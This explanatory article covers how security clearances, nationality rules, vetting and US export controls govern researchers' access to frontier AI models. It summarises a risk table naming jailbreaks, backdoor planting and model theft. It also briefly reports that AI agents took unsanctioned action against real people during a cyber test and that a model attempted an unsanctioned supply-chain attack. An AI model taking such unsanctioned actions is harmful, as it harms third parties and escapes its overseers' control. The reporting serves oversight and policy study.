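# Security clearance and nationality screening of researchers who seek access to frontier AI models

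## What access safety researchers need, and who decides whether they get it

Security clearances and nationality checks help governments and AI companies decide who may study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Almost anyone can use a released version of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, but safety research, which aims to find, measure and reduce the dangers of such models, often requires greater access. A researcher who wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a power company's network may need a version that does not refuse such requests, or one that has not been released yet. Whoever grants this access may first ask for a passport, run a background check or require a security clearance, which is a government's decision, after investigation, that a person may see classified information up to a given level.

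On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", including the company's own foreign employees. The two models were Anthropic's latest. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid the difficulties of complying.

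### From public queries to model weights

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI paper (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), describes three levels of access. With black-box access, a researcher can send prompts and read the replies, but sees little else. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gave to each possible next word, and sometimes the chance to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. White-box access gives the researcher full access to the training data, the developer's internal documents, the model's inner workings and the model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

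Dividing access into finer levels makes it easier to see where screening affects research. The lowest level is public queries, which are enough for a fair amount of useful work. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it flatters and agrees. Researchers need only send a model differently worded messages to do this kind of study.

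Tests of dangerous capabilities require more access, because a released model refuses dangerous requests and testers can learn little from a refusal about what the model could do if someone got past it. Testers therefore ask to query models with reduced safeguards. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes developers giving such versions to the US government's testing centre so that its staff can probe for national security risks.

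Pre-release access differs from later access more in timing than in depth. A tester may still only send prompts, but the developer can fix or hold back what the tester finds. In November 2025 AISI published results from alignment tests on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. RUSI warns against treating early access as better access, because developers concede that many of their evaluations are benign stand-ins for real use.

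With deeper access, researchers can read a model's internals, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. This makes possible what AISI calls white box control, in which a monitor checks the internal activity for signs of misbehaviour that the model's text may not show. Hurel and colleagues relay an argument for this access from Stephen Casper and others. Black-box testers can try only a limited number of prompts, their choice of prompts skews the result, and they may be wrong about what caused an output because they don't know how the developer built the model.

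The highest level of access lets a researcher change the weights or hold a copy of them, which makes it possible to test whether a safeguard survives tampering. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of protein models worked as a safeguard but would not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. AISI needed nobody's permission for this study because the models' weights were public. For a closed model, the developer has to either offer fine-tuning through its own systems or give researchers a copy of the weights, and a company that has spent billions on training has obvious reasons to dislike the second option.

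Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but researchers still disagree about what "sufficient" means.

### Who can say yes

The developer decides in most cases, because it has the model. RUSI describes the resulting standards as fragmented and ad hoc, with each company setting its own terms for governments, independent evaluators and security specialists who use models to find vulnerabilities in their own systems. Independent evaluators get access by agreement with the company. They include METR, which measures how much substantial work a model can carry out, and Apollo Research, which tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. Some companies have welcomed outsiders, but Hurel and colleagues note that others have allowed almost no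 outside access to unreleased models.

Some researchers get access to a company's models through an intermediary, such as a government institute or a national laboratory. The best-funded example is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. It tests models before and after release, works with outside teams and gives research grants. Between 2023 and 2025 it assessed 30 models.

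AISI cannot compel companies to hand anything over, so it relies on their goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. The request amounted to a nationality screen on the whole institute, although no individual British researcher had failed a check.

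The American counterpart has had three names. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the part of the Commerce Department that houses it, announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026). By October, CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

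The center's work has changed less than its name. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. According to SecureWorld, by May 2026 the center had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed more than 40 assessments.

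CAISSI is a small and unsettled gatekeeper. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its reports on model safety, although NIST is still taking comments on its draft guidance for evaluators. Collin Burns, one of its directors, lasted four days in the spring of 2026. He had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and White House officials objected to his Anthropic ties. A person's connections can therefore keep them out even when their citizenship is not at issue. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House.

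An executive order of June 2026 also asks developers to voluntarily preview certain models for the government before any other partner, and a classified threshold determines which models count. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished the accompanying test framework in August without publishing it. The administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Researchers whom the developer does not employ therefore cannot read the rules that give the government first access. By contrast, the EU's AI Office has a published legal power to require access to general-purpose models and to appoint independent experts to examine them. RUSI adds that companies are reluctant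 to give the office access because it is a regulator.

Some tests involve national laboratories because they require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is right, a tester has to know the right answer, and in the United States the people who know it work largely at Energy Department laboratories. The British government argued more generally in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can run national security evaluations, since these require very sensitive knowledge. CAISI lists the Energy Department among the agencies it works with on evaluations. Screening for this kind of work concerns the laboratory's secrets as much as the model's.

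### What the screening is meant to prevent

The RUSI paper has the fullest public list of the risks when a developer gives outsiders access. Hurel and colleagues compiled it from three workshops in late 2025 and from consultations, involving 39 experts in all. They had support from Google, which has an interest in how the question is settled. They name seven risks, plus weaponisation as a possible result, and rate how much each type of access contributes. "High" means the attack would be significantly harder without that access, and a dash means they gave no rating. Three of their access types cover most of the ladder above.

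| Risk | What happens | Sending queries | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | An adversary gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | An adversary learns enough about the training to build something similar | Low | Medium | – |
| Model manipulation | An adversary alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor | – | – | High |
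| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Someone leaks sensitive material by mistake | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | An intruder uses an evaluator's login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | An account outlives the project and an intruder exploits it | Medium | – | High |
| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model to do real harm | Medium | Medium | High |

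The paper calls these ratings "merely indicative", and some depend on how the researcher gets access. For instance, it rates the theft risk from changing a model's internals as only medium. That seems right for a researcher who fine-tunes through the company's interface, but too low for one who has a copy of the model's weights. The overall ranking is more convincing, with write access carrying the most risk and queries about the least. Screening that suits a researcher with the weights on a laptop would be excessive for one who sends prompts.

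Even queries carry some risk. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have built its own models by querying OpenAI's on a large scale. That would have been a misuse of a service open to ordinary customers, so stricter checks on safety researchers would not have prevented it.

Most of the paper's other examples have nothing to do with evaluators, as it acknowledges. Only the case of Meta's LLaMA began with a company giving a model to outside researchers. In February 2023 Meta distributed LLaMA to researchers it had approved, and the full model, including its weights, turned up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify the case as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors along with weak protections. Background checks are aimed at deliberate thieves and saboteurs, and at insiders whom a foreign state might pressure. They do much less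 to address carelessness or forgotten accounts, which is why personnel screening is only one of many controls the paper proposes.

Some incidents during testing are caused by the model and have nothing to do with the testers' nationality. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack that nobody had sanctioned.

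### Citizen, resident, foreign national, foreign person

American rules sort people by legal status, using similar terms that cover different groups. A permanent resident, or green-card holder, may live and work in the United States indefinitely but remains a citizen of another country. Under the Energy Department's rules, a "foreign national" is anyone without US citizenship, including green-card holders. Export law uses a narrower category, "foreign person", which excludes citizens, permanent residents, and protected refugees and asylees.

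Suppose an American AI company wants to show export-controlled technical details of a model to a machine-learning researcher from India who has a green card. Under export law she is not a foreign person, so the company can treat her as it would a citizen. Showing her the details would not be a deemed export, which is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country. But if she applies to test the same model at an Energy Department laboratory, the laboratory treats her as a foreign national and has to put her through its vetting for foreigners before she can start. With rare exceptions, she also cannot get a US security clearance until she becomes a citizen.

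When an order bars "any foreign national", as the June letter to Anthropic did, a green-card holder's job can depend on whose definition of the term applies. A researcher may face any of four screens, and passing one doesn't guarantee passing another.

| Screen | Who runs it | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | The government whose secrets are at stake | In the United States, almost everyone without citizenship, and citizens whom investigators judge to be a risk |
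| Export-control law | The US Commerce Department sets the rules; companies and universities apply them | Foreign persons, where releasing the technology to them requires a licence and nobody has obtained one |
| Vetting at government laboratories | The US Energy Department and its laboratories | Foreign nationals who have not passed review; at nuclear-weapons laboratories, citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who have no waiver |
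| Company checks | The AI developer | Anyone who fails the company's own tests of identity, background or ties |

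## Security clearances: how they are granted and who cannot get one

Most safety research on frontier models involves no state secrets, so most of the people who do it never need a security clearance. An outside researcher needs only the developer's agreement to measure how readily a model deceives its users or to examine its internal activity. She needs a clearance when the test questions, the correct answers or the results are classified. Even the highest clearance doesn't entitle her to use the model, and she still has to persuade the developer or an access intermediary to let her.

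### Safety work that involves secrets

The need for clearances is clearest in nuclear evaluations. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, and gives it a separate category called Restricted Data. An official could therefore reveal a secret by telling an uncleared tester whether a model's answer was right.

Most cyber testing happens in the open. The exception that matters most for policy is the classified threshold in the executive order of 2 June 2026. R&D World (2026) reported that this threshold is a benchmark of a model's skill at cyber operations. Researchers without a clearance can build their own benchmarks, but they can't check whether the official one measures what it should.

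That week President Trump signed a second directive, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), on AI in defence and intelligence. It orders defence and intelligence chiefs to draw up standard methods for testing AI systems "at appropriate classification levels", so some of the methods may be secret too. Some of this work has already begun. Small Wars Journal (2026), an online magazine on military affairs, describes an arrangement with Anthropic that places cleared AI specialists at the National Security Agency to evaluate and harden commercial frontier models.

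### From sponsor to decision

A researcher cannot apply for an American clearance on her own. According to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* (2026), a guide for companies that seek government contracts, a federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor her for a particular job. The contractor needs its own clearance, covering its premises and management, and many small nonprofits and university departments lack one. An independent evaluator therefore usually has to work for an organisation that already handles classified information.

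Once a researcher has a sponsor, she fills in a questionnaire about her past addresses and jobs, her relatives, her foreign travel and contacts, her debts and any drug use. The government has used the same three forms for more than 30 years. In April 2026 it began to replace them with a single form, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the senior officials who oversee federal vetting. Investigating agencies sent back 2.9% of submissions that spring because of missing fingerprints, incomplete packages and similar faults. Each one took an average of 12.5 days to correct.

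Investigators then check her answers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) is responsible for most of this work and, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025), for 85% of the federal government's clearance decisions. Investigators search criminal, financial and other records, and for the higher levels they interview the applicant and people who know her. These interviews are a large part of why clearances take so long, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity* by the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank.

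An official called an adjudicator reads the file and decides whether to grant the clearance. The rules are in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which has applied across the executive branch since June 2017. It has 13 guidelines: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology. The headings date from 1995, according to *New Security Clearance Requirements Issued* (2017), published by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances. Under each heading, SEAD-4 lists facts that raise a concern and facts that lessen it. The adjudicator weighs them together under the directive's "whole-person" approach and must refuse the clearance if doubt remains.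 The guidelines are public and have also served as a model for company vetting. RAND, a research organisation, urges anyone considering a job that requires a clearance to read them in full.

A clearance makes a researcher eligible to see secrets up to a given level, but whoever holds the information must also decide that she needs it for her work, a test known as need-to-know. For example, a clearance for nuclear work does not entitle a physicist to read about a cyber benchmark.

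After a refusal, the agency sends the applicant a written statement of its reasons. The applicant can ask for the documents behind it, reply in writing, hire a lawyer at their own expense and appeal to a higher panel. Employees of contractors can also ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Courts have rarely reviewed the merits of a refusal since the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance. If the sponsor gives up waiting for a decision, the process stops and the applicant has nothing to appeal.

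The government also keeps checking people after it has cleared them. It used to reinvestigate them every few years, but DCSA ended those reinvestigations at the end of June 2026 in favour of continuous vetting, in which automated record searches raise an alert when something changes. About 984,000 people in industry are now enrolled. At a meeting that ClearanceJobs covered, company representatives complained that nobody could tell them how long an alert would take to resolve. While an alert is open, the employee may keep working in her existing job but be unable to move to a new contract.

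### Levels and waiting times

Secret and Top Secret are the levels that matter most for AI work. The Energy Department, which is in charge of nuclear weapons, has two levels of its own, L and Q. The waits below are averages for people sponsored by private companies through DCSA, except the figure for compartmented access, which is the Institute for Law & AI's estimate.

| Level | What it opens | Wait |
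|---|---|---|
| Secret | Information whose release could seriously damage national security | 197 days |
| Top Secret | Information whose release could do exceptionally grave damage | 243 days |
| Top Secret with compartmented access | Intelligence that agencies keep in separate compartments and release only after further approval | At least six months, often a year or more |
| L (Energy Department) | Secret information, but only the lowest grade of Restricted Data | – |
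| Q (Energy Department) | Top Secret information and the higher grades of Restricted Data, including weapon designs | – |

The Energy Department publishes its clearance processing times separately. Its higher clearance level also takes longer to process, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics*.

For a Top Secret clearance, the 243 days consist of 20 to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the adjudicator's decision. A Secret clearance takes 21, 59 and 117 days for the same stages. In both cases, the decision is the longest stage. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that DCSA hopes to speed up background checks with AI. An official there described using it to make many small decisions and pass the results up to a human. Faster checks would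 shorten the investigation, but the decision would still take about four months unless the agency sped up that stage too.

It is hard to tell whether waits are getting longer or shorter, because the measure has changed. *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (ClearanceJobs, 2026) reported that DCSA's figures for industry early in 2026 were 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret. Those figures covered only the fastest 90% of cases, the measure Congress set in 2004. The newer figures average all cases, so some of the apparent slowdown comes from counting the slowest ones for the first time. Measured the old way, the time DCSA took to investigate people for the highest-risk posts, which include Top Secret ones, fell from 157 days in the summer of 2025 to 67 in the spring of 2026. But investigation is only one stage, and the Performance Accountability Council still considers the whole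 process much too slow. Its targets are 75 days for high-risk cases and 40 for moderate-risk ones, which include Secret.

There is reason to doubt even the better-looking numbers, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found significant reliability problems in the data that overseers use (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025). In separate testimony, GAO reported that average times for a first Top Secret clearance had grown longer from fiscal 2022 to 2025. The averages are good enough to show that a wait usually lasts months, but they are little help in predicting a particular applicant's wait. Someone with relatives in several countries will probably wait longer than average.

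Clearance delays also affect agencies that need technical staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American networks, had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

About 80% of people going through federal vetting can start work before it ends, after a preliminary determination (an early decision based on partial checks), according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). That figure is rough, because only about half of the agencies had recently replied to the request for data. It also covers all kinds of federal work, and starting a job does not in itself give someone access to classified information. To get that access before the final decision,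 a researcher needs an interim clearance, which an agency can issue if a first review finds no problems. The Institute for Law & AI's interviewees said that interim clearances can save several months, but that agencies differ in how often they issue them and some restrict the holder so heavily that the clearances are of little use.

### Non-citizens, foreign families and past drug use

Only US citizens can hold an American security clearance. A green-card holder generally must be a permanent resident for five years before applying for citizenship, and can begin the clearance process only after becoming a citizen.

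The one narrow exception for non-citizens is the Limited Access Authorization. A sponsor must show that the applicant has rare skills that a specific government project urgently needs, and that no suitable citizen is available. Investigators must also be able to check the last ten years of the applicant's life, which is difficult if she spent them in a country that won't cooperate. A successful applicant can see information up to the Secret level, but only what the government could release to her own country, so a Canadian has much better prospects than a Chinese citizen. The authorization does not cover Restricted Data, so it is no use for evaluations that involve weapon designs.

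The rule matters for AI because, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, immigrants make up a large share of the leading AI researchers in the United States. Many of them will never be eligible to start a background check.

Under SEAD-4, having relatives abroad does not automatically bar a citizen from a clearance, whatever the country. Suppose an evaluator came from China as a student, became an American citizen and still phones her parents in Shanghai every week. Under the guideline on foreign influence, the adjudicator asks whether somebody could use her parents to put pressure on her. The adjudicator considers whether the foreign government tries to obtain American secrets, whether her parents work for it, and how close she is to them. Her ties to the United States also matter, since a person with a career, a home and children there may be harder to pressure. Two adjudicators could reasonably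 reach different decisions on the same facts.

The questionnaire asks about close or continuing contact with foreigners, and a machine-learning researcher who has worked in several international teams may have many to report. A one-off conversation at a conference matters far less than a friendship or a financial tie. The rules on dual citizenship have become easier. Since June 2017, clearance holders across the government have been free to keep a foreign passport and, within limits, use it, as ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (2017) explained.

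Drug use is another obstacle, perhaps a common one in the AI industry. Federal law bars agencies from clearing anyone who is addicted to drugs or currently uses them illegally. SEAD-4 sets no fixed period after which past use stops counting. Experts interviewed by the Institute for Law & AI said that some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others disregard use from several years ago. Use within the year before the application is often disqualifying, even if the drug was marijuana and the state permits it. The institute worries that this will exclude or discourage people in places like Silicon Valley, though its evidence comes from the interviews, not a count of refusals. Concealing drug use can harm an application more than admitting it, because a false answer is a crime and raises a separate concern under the guideline on personal conduct.

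### Britain asks how long you have lived there

British vetting depends more on residence than on citizenship. The lightest check is the baseline personnel security standard, which covers identity, the right to work, employment history and criminal record. There are three levels of national security vetting above it. The Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) is for posts that could be useful to terrorists, Security Check (SC) clearance is for regular work with Secret material, and Developed Vetting (DV) is for regular work with Top Secret material. Some posts are open only to British nationals, but applicants usually need to have lived in the UK long enough for vetters to check their background.

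The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses this flexibility to recruit technical staff, who test the models. Its *Careers* page says it can hire people of almost all nationalities for these roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, which admit Commonwealth citizens and people with settled status, among others.

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for technical specialists in controlling AI agents is open to applicants of any nationality who can pass the baseline check, with a "strong preference" for people who are eligible for CTC. Someone who has just arrived in Britain would usually not be eligible, so her short time in the country could count against her even if her nationality does not.

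AISI gives two figures for how long applicants for SC clearance should have lived in the UK. According to its careers page, CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent residence, and DV at least ten. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* (2026), a job advertisement from June, requires SC and says applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years, or around ten for DV. A researcher who moved to London three years ago would usually meet the careers page's residence requirement for SC, but would normally have to wait two more years to meet the advertisement's. The advertisement is the safer guide for that job, because AISI tells applicants on its careers page to check each post. SC, a higher level of vetting than CTC, also makes sense for the job because the programme manager would deal with the Ministry of Defence and its laboratory,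 and help arrange access to classified computers. AISI offers to sponsor the clearance, so applicants don't need to hold it already.

Britain also requires many foreign researchers and postgraduates in sensitive subjects, including computer science, to get a certificate from the Foreign Office's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) before they apply for a visa. Officials consider whether the knowledge involved could help someone develop advanced weapons. Citizens of the United States, the European Union and a few other allies are exempt, but Chinese and Indian citizens are not. The certificate does not give access to secrets or replace vetting. The scheme mostly affects universities, so it could delay a researcher on an outside team that works with AISI, even if AISI would have been willing to hire her.

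AISI's American counterpart, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), has less freedom to hire foreign nationals. It is part of the Commerce Department and hires under federal rules that reserve nearly all permanent civil service jobs for US citizens. The duties of each post determine what further vetting is required. Since the center's main evaluations are unclassified, citizenship rules probably keep more researchers out of its staff jobs than clearance requirements do. An Indian researcher with no British passport could test unreleased models as an employee of the British government but would have little chance of getting an equivalent staff job in Washington.

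### Three researchers and a six-month project

Suppose a US government contractor begins a six-month evaluation of whether an unreleased model could help attack the electricity grid. Half the tasks use public material, and the rest use Top Secret reports about real intrusions. The contractor already has its approvals and access to the model, and three equally good researchers start on the same day.

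| Researcher | Public half | Classified half |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen without a clearance | Can start at once | At the average pace, decision on day 243, two months after the end |
| Citizen with a current Top Secret clearance | Can start at once | Within days if her clearance transfers smoothly, but weeks or months if it doesn't |
| Non-citizen | Can start at once, if the model's developer and export law allow it | Closed throughout |

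The uncleared citizen's investigation would finish on about day 117, and she would wait for the adjudicator for the rest of the project. Needing only a Secret clearance would hardly help, since the decision comes on day 197 on average. An interim clearance might help, but only if the agency that owns the reports let her read them with one. One of the Institute for Law & AI's interviewees said the Defense Department, now the Department of War, had recently cut the time to issue interim clearances to days or weeks.

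A researcher who already holds a clearance has a much easier time than one who doesn't, though how much easier depends on which agency granted it. Within the Department of War, a person who has already passed vetting can move to a new organisation within two days, the Performance Accountability Council reports. Moves between agencies can take weeks or months, according to the Institute for Law & AI, even when the existing clearance is as high as the new job requires. An unresolved alert from continuous vetting may also be an obstacle. A researcher who has been out of cleared work for more than 24 months has to get a new clearance.

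The non-citizen can work on the public half for six months and then leave. She could seek a Limited Access Authorization, but it wouldn't cover Top Secret information, and the contractor would have trouble arguing that no suitable citizen was available with two already on the team. A manager with a deadline will tend to look first for people who already have clearances, whether or not they are the best evaluators.

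### Clearing experts before a crisis

Governments sometimes need experts within days, but the Institute for Law & AI found that even the quicker routes for hiring them into the US government routinely take three to six months. The institute examined hiring law and interviewed people in government, companies, universities and nonprofits to study how the government could bring in outside specialists immediately if someone stole a frontier model's weights or used a model in a large cyberattack.

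Those routes also have gaps. One lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits and share the cost, but it excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. Another is open to company employees but forbids them to do work that regular staff already do. Even with a clearance, an engineer who owns stock in an AI company generally can't take part in government work that would directly affect the stock's value, though she may be the person who best understands the company's model when an incident involves it.

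The institute proposes a fast track for clearances that agencies could open in an emergency. Agencies would use interim clearances more and accept each other's clearances more quickly. The institute also proposes that agencies agree on how to treat past drug use, with shorter look-back periods or waivers for people whose skills are essential.

The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. Agencies would choose and clear specialists in advance, and the specialists would stay in their ordinary jobs until a crisis. Reservists would train together, perhaps twice a year, and serve for up to 130 days in any year. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency at least a little over $5,000, so clearing 500 people would start at about $2.5 million, before pay and training. The institute compares four possible homes for the corps: the White House, the Energy Department, the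 Department of Homeland Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some researchers at frontier AI companies told the institute they would be less likely to join if Homeland Security ran the corps.

The reserve reduces delay better than the fast track does, because an agency can finish the slow vetting before the researchers are urgently needed. Interim clearances are still useful for a specialist whom nobody thought to recruit. Both would mainly speed up clearance for people who could already pass. The institute acknowledges that the citizenship rule excludes many of the best researchers, but leaves the question for future work. A reserve on this plan could therefore be ready within hours but lack the person who knows most about the model in question.

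The government has adopted the basic idea. NSPM-11 gave the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government. The White House promises "top non-governmental experts" in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, interprets this as private-sector talent that agencies would use as needed. The memorandum has only one sentence on the reserve and doesn't specify who would clear the members, whether non-citizens could join, or what would happen to members' shares. Small Wars Journal called the concept "novel and untested" and listed clearance times among its practical problems.

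The 120 days ran out in early October 2026. The agencies could have met that deadline just by starting to plan, and it is unclear whether they have recruited or cleared anyone. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the White House gave its AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, that same month. Clayton already sets the government's clearance policy, and now leads a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

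## Export-control law: when showing a model to a foreign researcher counts as an export

Export-control law covers unclassified information, so a researcher who never sees a classified document may still need the US government's permission to learn how a model works. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of that law through the Export Administration Regulations. Under the deemed-export rule, an engineer in San Francisco can export controlled technology to China by explaining it to a Chinese colleague in the same office.

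### What counts as a deemed export

The rule covers technology and source code. Technology here means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, such as a design or a manufacturing method. Source code is a program as programmers write and read it. Giving a foreign person object code, the compiled form that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, according to BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*.

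A company's notes on how it trained a model might well be technology in this sense, but the company doesn't necessarily need a licence to share them. It has to check the Commerce Control List, which covers goods and know-how with military as well as civilian uses and shows when exporting them to a particular country requires a licence. Information that the regulations cover but the list omits is labelled EAR99, and a company can usually share it without a licence.

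A release happens when a foreign person learns the technology. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this can happen through a conversation, an email, or an inspection of equipment or a screen that reveals the technology. Sharing a password can require the same permission as sharing the technology, if the person sharing it knows what the password will unlock.

BIS treats the release as an export to the country where the foreign person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013 but apply the same test, give the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of Britain. He counts as British, even when visiting the United States. If he then becomes a British citizen and keeps his Indian passport, he still counts as British because his British citizenship is more recent. By the same logic,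 a Canadian who later became a permanent resident of China would count as Chinese. Where someone's status is unclear, BIS looks at family, professional and financial ties.

A researcher's employer can create a licence requirement even when the researcher's nationality does not. The Entity List names organisations to which exports need special permission. In another of the BIS examples, an Indian researcher on sabbatical from a listed organisation wants to join an American firm's training programme. Because he still works for the listed organisation, the firm needs a licence even for technology it could send to India without one. If he had left that job, his past employment there would not by itself create the requirement. A visiting AI researcher still on the payroll of a listed Chinese university would raise the same problem.

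The company needs a licence to show information to a foreign researcher if it would need one to send that information to the researcher's country and no exception applies. It might therefore need a licence to show slides to a Chinese evaluator who has no green card, but not to show them to a British one.

### What goes into an application

Each licence application covers one person, and BIS returns any that name more than one. Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), the employer submits the researcher's passport, visa and work permit, a letter of explanation, a résumé and a technology control plan, which sets out who may access the controlled information. The letter must identify the technology by its number on the control list, give the exact place where the researcher will receive it and describe what she will do with it; BIS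 does not accept "for research purposes" as a description.

The résumé submitted with a licence application covers the foreign researcher's place of birth, every citizenship she holds, and her education, jobs, publications and military service. The employer has to explain any gaps. Her latest citizenship or residence determines whether the employer needs a licence, but the rest of her history can affect whether it gets one.

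BIS's policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised people or uses, and if the employer accepts the conditions. The employer then reports every year on the researcher's job and immigration status. The researcher promises in writing not to pass the technology on without permission, and the approval lapses if her visa or work permit is no longer valid. If she gets a green card, she no longer needs a licence, so the reporting ends.

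The guidelines don't give a typical waiting time. The regulations allow the government 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but time spent on some checks doesn't count toward that limit. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that the employer must keep the applicant away from the controlled work in the meantime. An evaluator who needed a licence for a six-week test of an unreleased model could miss the whole test, even if BIS later approved her without difficulty.

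### When safety work is exempt

Most safety research doesn't require a licence application, because the regulations exclude published information. Information counts as published if the public can get it and is free to pass it on, as with a journal article, a talk at an open conference or a file on a public website. A manuscript also counts if its authors send it to co-authors, editors or reviewers, foreign or not, intending to publish it. A Chinese student in California can therefore study a model whose weights are public and help write the paper without anyone consulting BIS.

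The regulations similarly exclude technology that arises from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and on which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions.

The exclusion covers the results of the research, but Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* says it does not automatically extend to software or proprietary information that researchers receive to do the work. An outside evaluator who plans to publish everything she finds can still need a licence to read a developer's confidential technical documents if they contain technology on the list.

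Whether safety research counts as fundamental research also depends on the publication terms in the researcher's agreement with the developer. The developer may review a draft to remove confidential information it supplied or to protect a patent, as long as any delay to publication is temporary. But if it can also consider withholding the results, the work no longer qualifies, according to guidance from the University of California. A request for time to fix a newly discovered jailbreak doesn't clearly fall under either permitted kind of review. The finding can qualify once the publication restriction ends, but a foreign colleague may need to see it before then.

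A team can also lose the exclusion by withholding information for safety. Suppose biologists find that a model can supply a missing step in making a dangerous pathogen, and they leave that step out of their paper. Once they decide to keep the step restricted, it becomes subject to the regulations, and they would have to check the control list before discussing it with a foreign member of the team.

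Losing the exclusion does not by itself make a licence necessary. The results of a study of how often a model flatters its users wouldn't be on the control list, even if the study were under a strict publication veto. The loss matters most for work on weapons and cyberattacks, because those results are more likely to be on the list.

### Model weights and the rule nobody enforces

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce added the weights of the most advanced models to the control list. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, which BIS used as a rough proxy for what a model can do. Exporters would need a licence to send the weights to any country, with an exception for 18 allies if the recipient met security requirements. BIS would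 presume against approval for other countries, reasoning that someone who obtained the weights once could copy them everywhere.

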